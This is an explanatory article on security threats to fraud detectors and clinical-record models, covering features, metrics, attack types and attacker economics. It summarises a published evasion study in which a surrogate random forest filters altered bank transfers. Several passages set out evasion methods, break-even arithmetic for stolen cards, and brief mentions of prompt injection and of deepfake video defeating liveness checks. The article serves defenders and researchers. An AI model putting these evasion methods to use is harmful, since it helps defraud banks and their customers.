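# Security threats to machine learning in financial fraud detection and medical records

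## How fraud detectors and clinical-record models reach a decision

In machine learning, a program derives its decision rule from past examples instead of following a rule that a person wrote. Banks and card networks use it in *fraud detectors*, which score how likely payments are to be fraudulent and usually run alongside fixed rules. Hospitals use *clinical-record models*, which predict or recommend something from a patient's codes, measurements, images or notes. Health insurers use *claims models* to help decide whether to pay, deny or investigate a claim. Outsiders write part of nearly every record that these models score, and some of those outsiders gain when the score is wrong. The models therefore need protection against errors that people cause deliberately as well as ordinary errors.

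Large institutions widely use fraud detectors and clinical-record models. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's biggest banks, said in a March 2026 speech that nearly 90% of those banks use AI in some form. More than half use it to detect fraud and cybercrime, and about 30% use it for credit scoring. In the United States, the federal office for health technology policy found that 71% of 2,080 non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic record system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier (ASTP, 2025). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used such models, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

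These figures count institutions, so a bank that tries one model on one payment channel counts the same as a bank that screens every transfer. ASTP excluded hospitals that did not know the answer from its denominator. Neither source covers insurers' claims models.

### One card payment

In a hypothetical case, someone enters a cardholder's details in a web shop at 3:10 a.m. and submits a €900 payment. The request passes through the shop's payment processor and the card network to the bank that issued the card, which must respond while the buyer waits. The request contains *raw features*, the values submitted with this one transaction: the amount, time, merchant, country and buyer's IP address. On their own, these values do little to show whether the payment is fraudulent, because €900 is a routine amount for some customers and unheard of for others.

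The bank's system looks up the card's history and computes *aggregated features* from it. Suppose the customer made 18 payments totaling €720 in the past 30 days, an average of €40. The new €900 payment is €860 above that average and would raise the 30-day total to €1,620. It is also the first payment to this merchant and the first from this internet address. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues built features the same way for online bank transfers, using a banking group's records from 2012 to 2015. In one of their three feature sets, the amount was the only raw value, and the other 26 features came from history: counts and sums over an hour, a day and 30 days, the same counts and sums for each recipient account and each internet address, distances from the customer's average, and flags for a new recipient or a new address.

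This arrangement matters a good deal for security, because an attacker submits raw values and the model scores mostly aggregated ones. Carminati and colleagues give the example of a thief who takes €10,000 in 24 transfers over one day, or about €417 an hour. No single transfer looks large, but the day's count reaches 24 and the day's total €10,000, and a thief cannot reset either number. (Which altered records an attacker could really submit is a question for later.)

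A customer's transaction history helps less when the fraud starts from the customer's own device. Carminati and colleagues modelled two schemes. In the first, a thief steals login details and connects from elsewhere, which triggers the new-address flag. In the second, malicious software hijacks a transfer on the victim's computer and avoids the flag by using the victim's own address and session. A swindler who persuades the customer to pay leaves even less of a trace, because the customer makes the transfer. *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* (Montagner, 2026) reports that manipulation of payers accounted for over half of the fraudulent credit transfers reported in the European Economic Area in 2024. Card fraud there was mostly remote and used stolen credentials, as in the invented case.

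Fixed rules run before or alongside the model. A bank may refuse any card reported stolen or cap what a new card can spend in a day. It may also ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code on the customer's phone, which European law calls strong customer authentication. Debrecen Sun's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud highlights strong authentication effectiveness* (2025) reports that fraud was 17 times higher for card payments outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication requirement does not apply.

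The model then turns the features into a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the bank compares it with a *threshold*, the level above which it blocks a payment or sends it for review. Many systems need two thresholds. In a hypothetical case, the bank might approve payments that score below 0.70, block those above 0.95 and send the rest to an investigator. If the €900 payment scores 0.83, the bank holds it and someone calls the cardholder.

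How much a human reviewer can do varies. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) collected accounts from 13 banks, ten of which used AI for fraud detection. Their models ran in real time and raised alerts for investigators to follow up. Every bank involved a human in the process, but at some the human came in only afterwards, for instance when a client complained. Anyone who assesses a fraud detector should find out when human review happens, because a reviewer who comes in only after a complaint cannot stop the payment.

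### Why trees remain common

The score usually comes from decision trees. A tree is a chain of yes-or-no splits (is the amount more than €500 above the average? is the merchant new?) that ends in a number. One tree is a crude instrument, so *gradient boosting* adds up hundreds of small ones. Training starts from a constant and adds one tree at a time:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x)

Here x is the payment's list of features, F_{m−1} is the sum so far, h_m is the new tree and η is a small number, often near 0.1, that keeps any one tree from dominating. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) converts the sum into a probability of fraud. Training fits each new tree to the remaining errors, which in the standard version are y − p, where y is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment. A fraud that currently scores 0.1 has an error of 0.9, so the new tree raises the score of payments like it. A legitimate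 payment with the same score has an error of −0.1 and has little effect on the new tree.

Boosted trees suit payment data. Each split depends only on whether a value is above or below a cut, so a model can use euros, counts and yes-or-no flags together without rescaling them, and a computer can run through a few hundred short trees very quickly. Neural networks, which pass the features through layers of weighted sums, have not replaced boosted trees. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *FraudBench*, a set of robustness tests for financial models, that deep networks do not consistently beat trees on typical tables of data. They include a boosted-tree model because it remains a common choice in production.

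Banks that took part in European Central Bank (ECB) workshops named gradient boosting as a typical technique, and none of them used generative AI to detect fraud. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) describe the same workshops in *AI's impact on banking* and add that neural networks are also used, mainly in fraud detection. They warn against generalising from so small a sample, and the findings rely on the banks' own accounts.

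### Late labels and retraining

A model of this kind needs past payments correctly labeled as fraudulent or legitimate, and the correct labels arrive late. For card fraud, the label often comes from a *chargeback*, in which the cardholder disputes an unfamiliar charge and the bank reverses the payment. That can take weeks or months. Until then, the bank's records list the fraud as a legitimate payment, so a model trained on last week's data would learn from many wrong labels. Waiting for the labels to settle makes them more accurate, but the model then learns from older fraud.

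Some transactions never receive a reliable fraud label. If the bank blocks a payment, no chargeback can follow, so the bank cannot tell whether the payment was fraudulent unless somebody asks the customer. Investigators look mainly at alerts, so confirmed frauds tend to resemble what the previous model already flagged. A fraud that neither the bank nor the cardholder noticed stays in the training data labelled as legitimate.

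Banks must retrain their models because the behaviour of customers and fraudsters keeps changing. Customers move house, travel and take up new ways of paying. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, say detectors have to adapt continuously because habits change. Fraudsters also deliberately change their methods. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, asks banks to monitor performance continuously for such drift and to have a procedure ready for a model that behaves unexpectedly.

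A model can be continuously adapted without updating itself. None of the 13 workshop banks allowed self-learning after deployment. Reviewers' findings went back to the developers, and a changed model could be tested before release. The delay helps security by giving staff a chance to inspect new training data, but it also lets a new kind of fraud keep working until the next release.

### One hospital stay

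Many people add to a hospital record over several days. Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives with a cough and a fever. A clerk enters her age and insurer, and a nurse records her temperature, pulse and blood pressure. The laboratory adds her blood test results. A doctor writes a note in ordinary prose and enters a diagnosis code for pneumonia, one of many thousands of standard codes for diseases and procedures. The record also includes codes from earlier stays, some of them at other hospitals.

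A clinical-record model turns the patient's record into features much as a bank's model does with its data. Some features are raw, such as the latest pulse, and others are aggregated, such as the rise in pulse over six hours or the number of admissions in the past year. Notes need separate handling. A program may search them for particular terms, or a language model may process the full text. The output is again a score, such as the risk that the patient will need intensive care within a day, and a nurse receives an alert if the score exceeds the hospital's threshold. The federal definition of predictive AI, quoted in TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*, also covers readmission risk, early detection of disease, missed appointments and treatment recommendations. According to ASTP, the most common use in the 2024 survey was predicting how inpatients' health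 would change, and billing was among the fastest-growing uses.

The same record is also used for billing. After discharge, a coder reads the notes and finalizes the diagnosis and procedure codes. The hospital sends those codes to the insurer as a claim, and under many payment schemes a more serious diagnosis brings a larger payment. The insurer first applies fixed rules, such as checking that the procedure fits the diagnosis and that the hospital hasn't billed it twice. A claims model then scores the remaining claims. The insurer pays those with low scores and denies, investigates or requests documents for those with high scores. A single diagnosis code can therefore raise a patient's risk score on the ward and the hospital's income a month later, and the person who enters it may be thinking of only one of these effects.

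Labels for medical data also arrive late. An insurer may learn that a claim was false only when auditors compare it with the full chart, long after payment, and auditors examine a small and far from random share of claims. Clinical labels can also mislead because treatment changes the outcome. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside and the patient recovers, the record shows a high score and no crisis, which looks like a false alarm. If a hospital retrains on such cases without accounting for the treatment, the next model will learn to give low scores to similar patients, even though they need the same care.

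### Measuring detection when fraud is rare

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a detector flags 1,000 payments, including 80 of the frauds. *Recall* is the share of all frauds that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are fraud, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. Investigators therefore review about 11 or 12 legitimate payments for each fraud caught.

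Accuracy, the share of all payments that the detector classifies correctly, is misleading here. The detector correctly classifies 80 frauds and 98,980 legitimate payments out of 100,000, so it is 99.06% accurate. A model that approves every payment catches no fraud, yet it is 99.9% accurate.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. If the bank raises it until only 200 alerts remain, and these catch 50 frauds, precision rises to 25% while recall falls to 50%. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the *PR-AUC*. A perfect detector has a PR-AUC of 1, while one that scores payments at random has a PR-AUC of roughly the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.001 in this example. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC as their main measure because it reflects how well a model finds the rare class. A popular alternative, ROC-AUC,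 plots recall against the share of legitimate payments that the model flags. This can make a fraud detector look better than it is, because the 920 false alarms above are only 0.92% of legitimate payments, even though somebody has to investigate them.

PR-AUC can also mislead, because it depends on the share of fraud in the test data. A supplier's PR-AUC therefore means little without that share. A detector that catches 80% of fraud and falsely flags 0.92% of legitimate payments has a precision of about 76% when 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, the rate in IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments that Zeng and colleagues use. At 0.1%, the rate in the example, the same detector's precision is 8%. Carminati and colleagues put the usual range for banking datasets at 0.1% to 1%, and they added synthetic frauds at about 1% to their own dataset, from which the bank had removed the real ones.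 Debrecen Sun reports that fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of transactions across the European Economic Area in 2024. If the share by number of payments were the same, or one in 50,000, the detector's precision would fall below 0.2%.

The measure also does not account for the size of each fraud, so missing a €9,000 fraud counts the same as missing a €9 one. All of these numbers describe performance on fraud that nobody has adapted to evade the detector.

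### Kinds of attack

Security engineers sort attacks by the harm they do. An attack on *integrity* makes the system decide wrongly in the attacker's favour, an attack on *availability* stops it from serving its users, and an attack on *confidentiality* extracts information that should stay private. A large number of false alarms is enough to harm availability, because a team that can review 1,000 alerts a day cannot review 5,000, and clinicians who receive too many false warnings stop reading them.

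*Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, a thief might choose payment amounts and times that resemble the victim's habits. Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion the main threat to fraud detectors because fraudsters can submit payments but can rarely access the training data.

*Poisoning* means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model makes errors. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters could inject enough transactions to sway a large payment system, because such systems process so many. This argument is weaker for a hospital model trained on a few thousand patients. In a *backdoor* attack, a special case of poisoning, the attacker plants a rule that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present, so ordinary tests don't reveal the rule.

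*Data leakage* here means that a model's behaviour reveals something about the people in its training data. The basic form is *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in that data. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, confirming that someone's record was included would disclose their diagnosis. *Model copying* means sending a model many inputs and training a *surrogate model* on its outputs. The copy may be valuable in itself, but it also lets an attacker test fraudulent payments without submitting them to the real system.

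*Prompt injection* is text planted in a language model's input to change what the model does. A boosted tree that scores numbers is not vulnerable to it, but a language model that summarises clinical notes or claim letters is. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US hospitals had generative AI in their record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. By September 2026, nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks used generative AI for at least one purpose, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

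### What the attacker knows

A test also has to assume how much the attacker knows. The attacker knows everything about the model's internals in a *white-box* attack, something about them in a *grey-box* attack, and nothing in a *black-box* attack. Lunghi and colleagues point out that these terms can mislead, since an attacker may have part of the training data but not know what kind of model the bank runs. Carminati and colleagues address this by listing each item of knowledge separately, and they split the black-box case in two.

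| Setting in Carminati and colleagues | Training data | Features | Algorithm and parameters | Victim's past payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Grey-box | Unknown | Known | Unknown | One month |
| Black-box with data | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Black-box | Unknown; attacker has other payment data | Unknown | Unknown | One month |

Even the weakest attacker in the table has a month of the victim's payment records. This assumption is reasonable because anyone who has broken into an online bank account can read its history. The white-box attacker might be an intern at the bank. A more ordinary insider in health care is a billing department that submits thousands of claims and receives a decision on each, which gives it legitimate access to a large set of examples of how the insurer's model decides claims.

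Using outside suppliers may increase the number of people who know how a bank's fraud detector works. The ECB said in a March 2026 speech that banks rely more on external providers for fraud detection than for credit scoring, though seven of the ten workshop banks with fraud models had developed theirs in-house. If several banks buy the same product, an attacker may be able to use what they learn about it at one bank against another.

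Keeping a fraud detector's details secret may not be enough to protect it. In Carminati and colleagues' experiments, giving attackers more knowledge, short of full white-box knowledge, did not significantly raise their success. The data are more than a decade old and cover only bank transfers, but a bank that counts secrecy among its defences should test whether it works on its own system.

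## Working out who gains from a wrong decision, and how much

Attacking a model takes time and money, so people do it when they expect a return. A bank, insurer or hospital can plan its defences better if it first writes down who would profit from each error its model can make. These errors include wrongful approvals, which thieves want, and wrongful refusals, which some people also profit from.

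| Who gains | The wrong decision | What they gain | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card thief | The detector approves a purchase made with stolen details | Goods to resell, or cash | The price of the details, and the card itself once the bank blocks it |
| Mule network, which moves stolen money through other people's accounts | The detector approves a transfer into or out of a mule's account | A share of each transfer | New accounts to replace the ones that banks freeze |
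| Scammer | The detector approves a transfer that a deceived customer ordered | The whole transfer | Hours or weeks of persuasion |
| Merchant | The detector approves a doubtful sale on which the bank bears the loss | The sale | Disputes, and perhaps the right to accept cards |
| Cardholder who falsely disputes a purchase ("friendly fraud") | The bank treats an honest sale as fraud | A refund on goods the cardholder keeps | A closed account, if the bank notices |
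| Health care provider | The claims model passes a bill for more than the provider did | The excess payment | Audits, repayment, prosecution |
| Health insurer | Its own claims model denies a valid claim | The money it would have paid | Appeals and regulators' penalties |
| Extortionist | A model fails so badly that its owner will pay to end the failure | A ransom | Access to the system, or enough accounts to flood it |
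| Rival business | The detector blocks a competitor's honest customers | Customers who go elsewhere | Payments or complaints that make the competitor look risky |

Several of these parties may share the gain from one crime. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes a South American gang that took over victims' phone numbers to intercept their passcodes, changed their delivery addresses and ordered new credit cards in their names. Storekeepers then charged purchases to the cards to turn the credit into money. A bank that examined only the cardholders' accounts would miss the shops that processed many of the stolen cards.

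The gain also depends on how the criminal turns an approved payment into money. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, describes criminals who advertise discounted goods on fake social media profiles. When a customer orders something, the criminal buys it from a genuine shop with someone else's card details and keeps the customer's payment. The criminal gets cash without having to resell stolen goods.

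The insurer is unusual among those who gain from a wrong decision because it owns the model that makes the error. If it sets the threshold so that the model denies too many claims, it saves money without anyone breaking in or altering a record. Patients therefore need someone other than the insurer to check those denials.

The rival is the most speculative entry. Fraud statistics count stolen money, so they would not include customers a company lost because a rival deliberately caused it to refuse them. Honest customers are also often refused by mistake. According to American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*, the payment company Adyen found that half of merchants reported such refusals. Adyen sells fraud tools, but even if the true figure were much lower, a rival's sabotage would be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes.

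### Gain minus cost

Having listed the parties, a defender needs to estimate how much effort each would put in. Much of the research on evasion grew up around images, where the usual attacker makes a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers express this as a cap on the distance between the original image x and the altered image x*:

‖x* − x‖_p ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a distance between two lists of numbers (with p = 2, the ordinary straight-line distance), and ε is a small limit the researcher picks.

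*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) argues that limiting attacks to imperceptible changes makes little sense for payments. Its example is a fraudulent payment of $200 from an Android phone. It is unclear whether a change to $201 counts as imperceptible, and there is no natural measure of distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. The more serious objection is that the thief has no reason to keep the change small. A thief who raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it approved makes ten times as much money. The bank has no earlier version to compare the payment with, because the thief never submitted one.

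A cost function, c(x, x*), replaces distance. It measures what the attacker spends to turn record x into record x*, in dollars if money is what limits the attacker. It is zero only when nothing changes. Costs can add up over several features, and changing a feature in one direction can cost more than changing it back. A new bank account costs a thief almost nothing, but one with two years of normal activity takes two years to build or money to buy.

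Kireev and colleagues define two kinds of attacker. A *cost-bounded* attacker has a fixed budget and accepts any workable change within it:

c(x, x*) ≤ ε

This solves the problem of units but still treats a $20 fraud and a $2,000 fraud as equally worth having. A *utility-bounded* attacker also counts the gain g(x*), the money a successful attack brings in:

u = g(x*) − c(x, x*)

The attack goes ahead only if u is at least τ, the smallest profit the attacker will accept. Suppose that τ is $50 and that altering a payment costs $20. A $200 payment leaves $180 and is worth the trouble. A $60 payment leaves $40, so the attacker drops it. If the alteration doesn't affect the gain, the rule amounts to a separate budget for each payment, g(x) − τ, which here is $150 for the larger payment and $10 for the smaller. A bank that prepares for the same effort on both will put too little protection on the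 first. (In their experiments, defences that gave every record equal weight could indeed do worse against attackers who cared about value.)

The formula depends on accurate figures, but the bank cannot see the attacker's finances. Kireev and colleagues point out that the bank needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If a model resists someone who can alter a payment for $5, it also resists someone who must spend $20. They also suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected monetary loss from getting caught.

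The formula has no term for the chance of failure, because Kireev and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model, see the score and submit only records that will pass. An insider or someone with a good surrogate model might be able to do that. A thief with a batch of stolen cards usually learns the bank's decision by attempting a real payment, so the calculation for card payments also has to include failed attempts.

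### When a stolen card pays for itself

Take a thief who pays $20 for a stolen card and makes $200 from a successful purchase; the prices are invented. If the thief gets one attempt per card and the bank approves a share p of the attempts, the expected profit per card is

200p − 20

which is zero when p is 10%. At that rate nine cards in ten bring in nothing and the tenth pays for them all. A detector that stops 85% of the attempts looks strong on paper, but the thief still earns an average of $10 a card.

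If the bank blocks each card after its first refusal, the thief gets one attempt per card. Suppose instead that the bank refuses the payment but leaves the card open, so that the thief can try up to five times and stops after one success. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^5. The thief breaks even when this chance is 10%, which requires a p of only about 2.1%. Blocking the card after one refusal therefore raises the pass rate the thief needs almost fivefold, from about 2.1% to 10%, without any change to the model.

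A lower payment limit works through the gain. If it cuts the thief's takings from $200 to $100, the break-even rate doubles.

| Thief's gain from one success | Pass rate needed if the bank blocks the card after one refusal | Pass rate needed if the thief gets five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10% | 2.1% |
| $100 | 20% | 4.4% |
| $50 | 40% | 9.7% |

In practice, earlier attempts on a stolen card affect whether later ones succeed. A fifth payment within ten minutes looks more suspicious than the first, which helps the bank, but the thief may also learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. A bank can measure this by comparing how often second and third attempts succeed in its own records.

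Blocking a card after its first refused payment does much less against a thief whose payments seldom fail. The thief can keep buying until that refusal, so a pass rate of p gives an average of p/(1 − p) successful purchases per card. At a pass rate of 10% that is about 0.11 purchases, hardly more than before. At 80% it is four purchases, or $800 from a $20 card. A cap on total spending is more effective against someone who can reliably get past the detector. A $50 limit on each payment would not be enough, because a thief who wants $200 could make four purchases. Caps also block some honest customers' purchases, so a bank cannot keep lowering them.

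The answer is also sensitive to the price of a card. If thieves buy in bulk at $5 each, the first break-even rate falls from 10% to 2.5%. This is the practical reason to follow Kireev and colleagues in using the lowest credible cost.

The same arithmetic shows when a more technical attack would be worth buying. Suppose a surrogate model costs $15,000 to build and raises the pass rate from 30% to 45%. Each card then earns an extra $30 on average, so the model pays for itself after 500 cards. A thief with 20 cards would lose money on it, but a group with thousands would profit. Some groups may operate at that scale. Adyen says that 5% of identities account for 58% of fraud by value, and takes this as a sign of coordination.

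### What fraud costs

The defender can get a sense of which gains are large from actual losses. Worldwide card fraud cost card issuers, merchants and payment processors $33.41 billion in 2024, according to Nilson Report's *Issue 1298* (2025), slightly less than the $33.83 billion of 2023. Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* puts the 2024 loss at 6.4 cents for every $100 of card spending and cash withdrawals.

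Britain has newer and more detailed figures. In 2025, UK Finance's members recorded £594.9 million of unauthorised card fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, and £576.4 million of *authorised push payment* fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. There were nearly 3.8 million cases of card fraud, averaging £158 each, and about 248,000 authorised scams, averaging roughly £2,300. These scams made up 6% of all fraud cases but 45% of all losses. A detector that a bank tunes to catch as many frauds as possible will therefore concentrate on card fraud, where the average loss is much smaller.

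These figures include money that banks later recovered, and they count defrauded cards or accounts rather than people. They also measure what victims and banks lost, which can be more than the criminal gained, because resold goods fetch less than their shop price and money mules take a share.

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025), citing the same report, attributes €2.5 billion of the 2024 total to credit transfers and €1.3 billion to cards.

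Health care has no comparable figure. INTERPOL finds strong signs that medical insurance fraud is growing worldwide but gives no total for it, and its assessment leaves out fraud against governments, which pay for much of the world's health care. It mentions annual losses of more than $7 billion for German insurers, but those are mainly from motor insurance. Many false claims are discovered only in audits, so an insurer can estimate its own losses by auditing a random sample of paid claims, including those its model did not flag.

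### Deceiving a person or exploiting a model

Criminals obtained most of this money by deceiving people. Authorised scams involve such deception by definition. In the European Economic Area, it was the main type of credit transfer fraud in nearly every country that supplied data, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Many card frauds also begin with deception. UK Finance says that criminals persuade cardholders to reveal one-time passcodes, then use them to approve a purchase or to register the card in a digital wallet on the criminal's own phone.

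In this kind of fraud, the detector still scores the payment and lets it through. But the criminal does not need to know anything about the detector, because the customer makes the payment or hands over the passcode.

The same holds for the best-known frauds that involve AI. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee in Hong Kong who transferred company money after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues, and a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer after hearing a cloned voice. In both cases the criminals used AI to deceive staff, and neither account involves an attack on a model that scored payments.

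UK Finance sorts card fraud by how the criminal got the card or its details, and authorised scams by the story the victim believed. Neither list has a category for payments altered to get a lower fraud score, so nobody can tell how much of Britain's £1.28 billion of payment fraud in 2025, if any, came from attacks on fraud detectors.

Some frauds would be hard to classify even with a better list. Investment scams often start with small payments, which UK Finance says may not look unusual and make the larger ones that follow harder to detect. INTERPOL describes the same pattern and says the fraudster pays back the first sums with a supposed profit to win the victim's trust. Those early payments also give the customer a history with the recipient, so the detector no longer treats the recipient as new when the big transfer comes, whether or not the scammer planned this.

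### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

Criminals' own use of AI increases their profit by lowering their costs or raising their gains. INTERPOL (2026) announced in March that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. In the full assessment, INTERPOL calls this figure an estimate and cites only one post to support it, by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

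Chainalysis looked among known cryptocurrency scammers for those who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. These operations took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* describes the ratio of 4.5 as one of revenue. The ratio of profits could be higher or lower, depending on what each operation spent on staff, tools and laundering.

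The comparison also doesn't show that the AI tools caused the difference. Large, well-funded gangs may be more likely to buy them. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the operations with AI links made 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the rest. That is nine times as many transfers for 4.5 times the money, which suggests that they took less per transfer, if both groups operated for about the same length of time. Any scammer who bought AI tools in some other way, or used free ones, would be counted in the comparison group.

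The estimate is reasonable evidence that scammers who buy AI tools run bigger operations. A bank should not use it to multiply its expected card losses by 4.5, and it is not evidence of how often criminals attack fraud detectors.

### Are attacks on models rare, or do they go unrecorded?

The case that such attacks are rare rests on how well simpler fraud works. UK Finance reports that British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, so about 30p got through. That is a share of value, and the share of attempts may differ. But if 30% of attempts passed in the invented example, the thief would make an average of $40 on each $20 card without studying the detector. Criminals can also move to where controls are weaker. The *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* from AusPayNet, the industry body, reports that online fraud on Australian cards cost A$10.75 per A$1,000 spent at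 overseas merchants and A$0.75 at domestic ones. AusPayNet attributes the gap to obligations that it can enforce only in Australia.

BioCatch, which sells fraud detection and contributed a foreword to UK Finance's report, says malware and remote-access attacks have declined as criminals turn to manipulating people. It has a commercial interest in that view, since its products analyse customers' behaviour, but the growth in authorised scams supports it.

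The opposing argument is that banks would rarely recognise an attack on a model. Whether a thief altered a payment to evade the detector or the detector simply missed it, the bank sees a low fraud score, an approval and, weeks later, a dispute. Investigators then record how the thief obtained the card, not how the payment got past the detector. Banks also have little reason to publish a weakness that other criminals could use.

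There is better evidence of attacks on the automated "liveness" checks that many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use to confirm that a new customer is a real person in front of a camera. Criminals now feed synthetic video directly into these checks. The Next Web cites research by Socure, an identity-verification company, which found that this defeats standard checks about 58% of the time, costs roughly $20 and takes about half an hour. Socure sells a defence against these attacks, so its numbers need independent confirmation. Still, UK Finance's partners and INTERPOL also report that criminals use deepfakes to get past identity checks. These criminals attack a model when it blocks their access to money and the attack is cheap.

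The disagreement is partly about what counts as an attack. The average remote purchase fraud in Britain fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance attributes the lower loss per case to stronger authentication, but thieves who had learned to keep payments below the amounts that trigger a refusal would produce the same pattern. Changing the amount to get a lower score is evasion even when done by trial and error, and by that definition evasion is probably routine. If the term covers only attacks that use a surrogate model or an algorithm to search for payments that will pass, there is no good public evidence of how common they are.

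The economic argument is persuasive for now, since most thieves can make money without such methods, but it gets weaker as defences improve. If a bank blocks enough ordinary fraud to make it unprofitable, some thieves will give up or go elsewhere, and those with enough cards to spread the cost will have their first good reason to invest in a surrogate model. Low losses from simple fraud are therefore a poor reason to skip testing against the more technical kind. A bank can look for evidence of such attacks in its own records by checking whether the frauds it approved came after refused payments that differed in only one or two values.

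## Testing a payment fraud detector against altered transactions

A bank's own records can show whether thieves already vary their payments to get past its detector. To learn what a more skilled attacker could do, the bank has to run test attacks on the detector and measure how much fraud gets through. It has few published tests to copy. According to a survey chapter by Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026), researchers have largely ignored card fraud detection.

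### A thief with a surrogate model

Carminati and colleagues published a detailed test in 2020. The only earlier test they cite is a 2018 study, also led by Carminati, in which fraudulent payments imitated a customer's normal behaviour. The 2020 test used two sets of a banking group's transfers, 548,833 from January 2012 to August 2013 and 470,801 from October 2014 to February 2015. The researchers worked with bank staff to model their synthetic frauds on common criminal schemes. They trained six detectors on the later records up to January and simulated attacks on them for February.

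The simulated attacker can read the victim's recent payments. The stolen money goes to a mule's account, so the attacker chooses only the amount and time of each transfer. A surrogate model stands in for the bank's detector. In every test where the attacker lacked full knowledge, the surrogate was a *random forest*, which trains hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes.

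The attack starts with an amount for the transfer. A program then lists times that would place the transfer inside or outside the hour, day, week or month over which a detector counts payments. For each time, it computes the aggregated features that the bank would compute from the victim's history. The surrogate model scores each version of the transfer, and the attacker submits only those that it does not label as fraud. Because the program computes the features from a raw payment, every transfer in the test is one that a customer could make.

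The bank's detector flags the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, since investigators can check about that many. Whether a transfer is flagged therefore depends partly on the other transfers that month. If other people's payments scored higher than the attacker's, some of the attacker's transfers would no longer be flagged.

The table shows the results when the attacker knew nothing about the detector and tried to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim. The second column gives the share of ordinary synthetic fraud that the same detector missed before the attack.

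| Detector | Ordinary fraud missed | Evasion rate | Attacks detected | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 93% | €650,507 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 6.4% | 80% | 69% | €1,265,751 |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 44% | €1,585,267 |
| Random forest combined with an anomaly detector and analysts' feedback | 10.3% | 54% | 100% | €339,544 |
| Logistic regression, a single weighted sum of the features | 53.8% | 100% | 0% | €2,329,885 |
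| Banksealer, the system the bank was using | 88.5% | 95% | 6% | €2,144,541 |

The highest evasion rates are the least useful for judging the attack. Banksealer accepted 95% of the altered transfers, but it had already missed 88.5% of the ordinary fraud, partly because the researchers kept the bank's own settings instead of tuning it as they did the other detectors. The random forest's result is more informative because its miss rate rose from about 4% to 63%. A supplier who quotes an evasion rate should therefore also give the detector's miss rate on unaltered fraud.

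The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but six results in the full table are lower. Two are for the combined detector, which had the 54% rate above and a 45% rate when the attacker held the bank's training data. The other four are for the random forest and range from 52% to 59%.

Partial knowledge made little difference. An attacker with the bank's own training data evaded the random forest slightly less often (57% to 59%) than one with old records (60% to 63%). With full knowledge, the evasion rate was 100% against every detector, because the attacker ran an exact copy of the detector and submitted only the transfers that the copy passed. The useful measure in that test is the share of planned transfers that the copy passed, which was 39% for the random forest and 99.5% for logistic regression.

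### When one caught transfer exposes the rest

The random forest accepted 63% of the altered transfers but still detected 93% of the attacks, because an attack counts as detected if the detector flags any transfer from the victim's account. The evasion rate is measured per transfer, and the *attack detection rate* per victim.

One flagged transfer can be enough to stop the theft, even if the detector scored all the other payments as harmless. For example, an investigator calls the customer, who says he never made the transfer. The investigator then checks the account, finds a dozen other payments to the same new recipient, freezes the account and asks the receiving bank to hold any money that is left.

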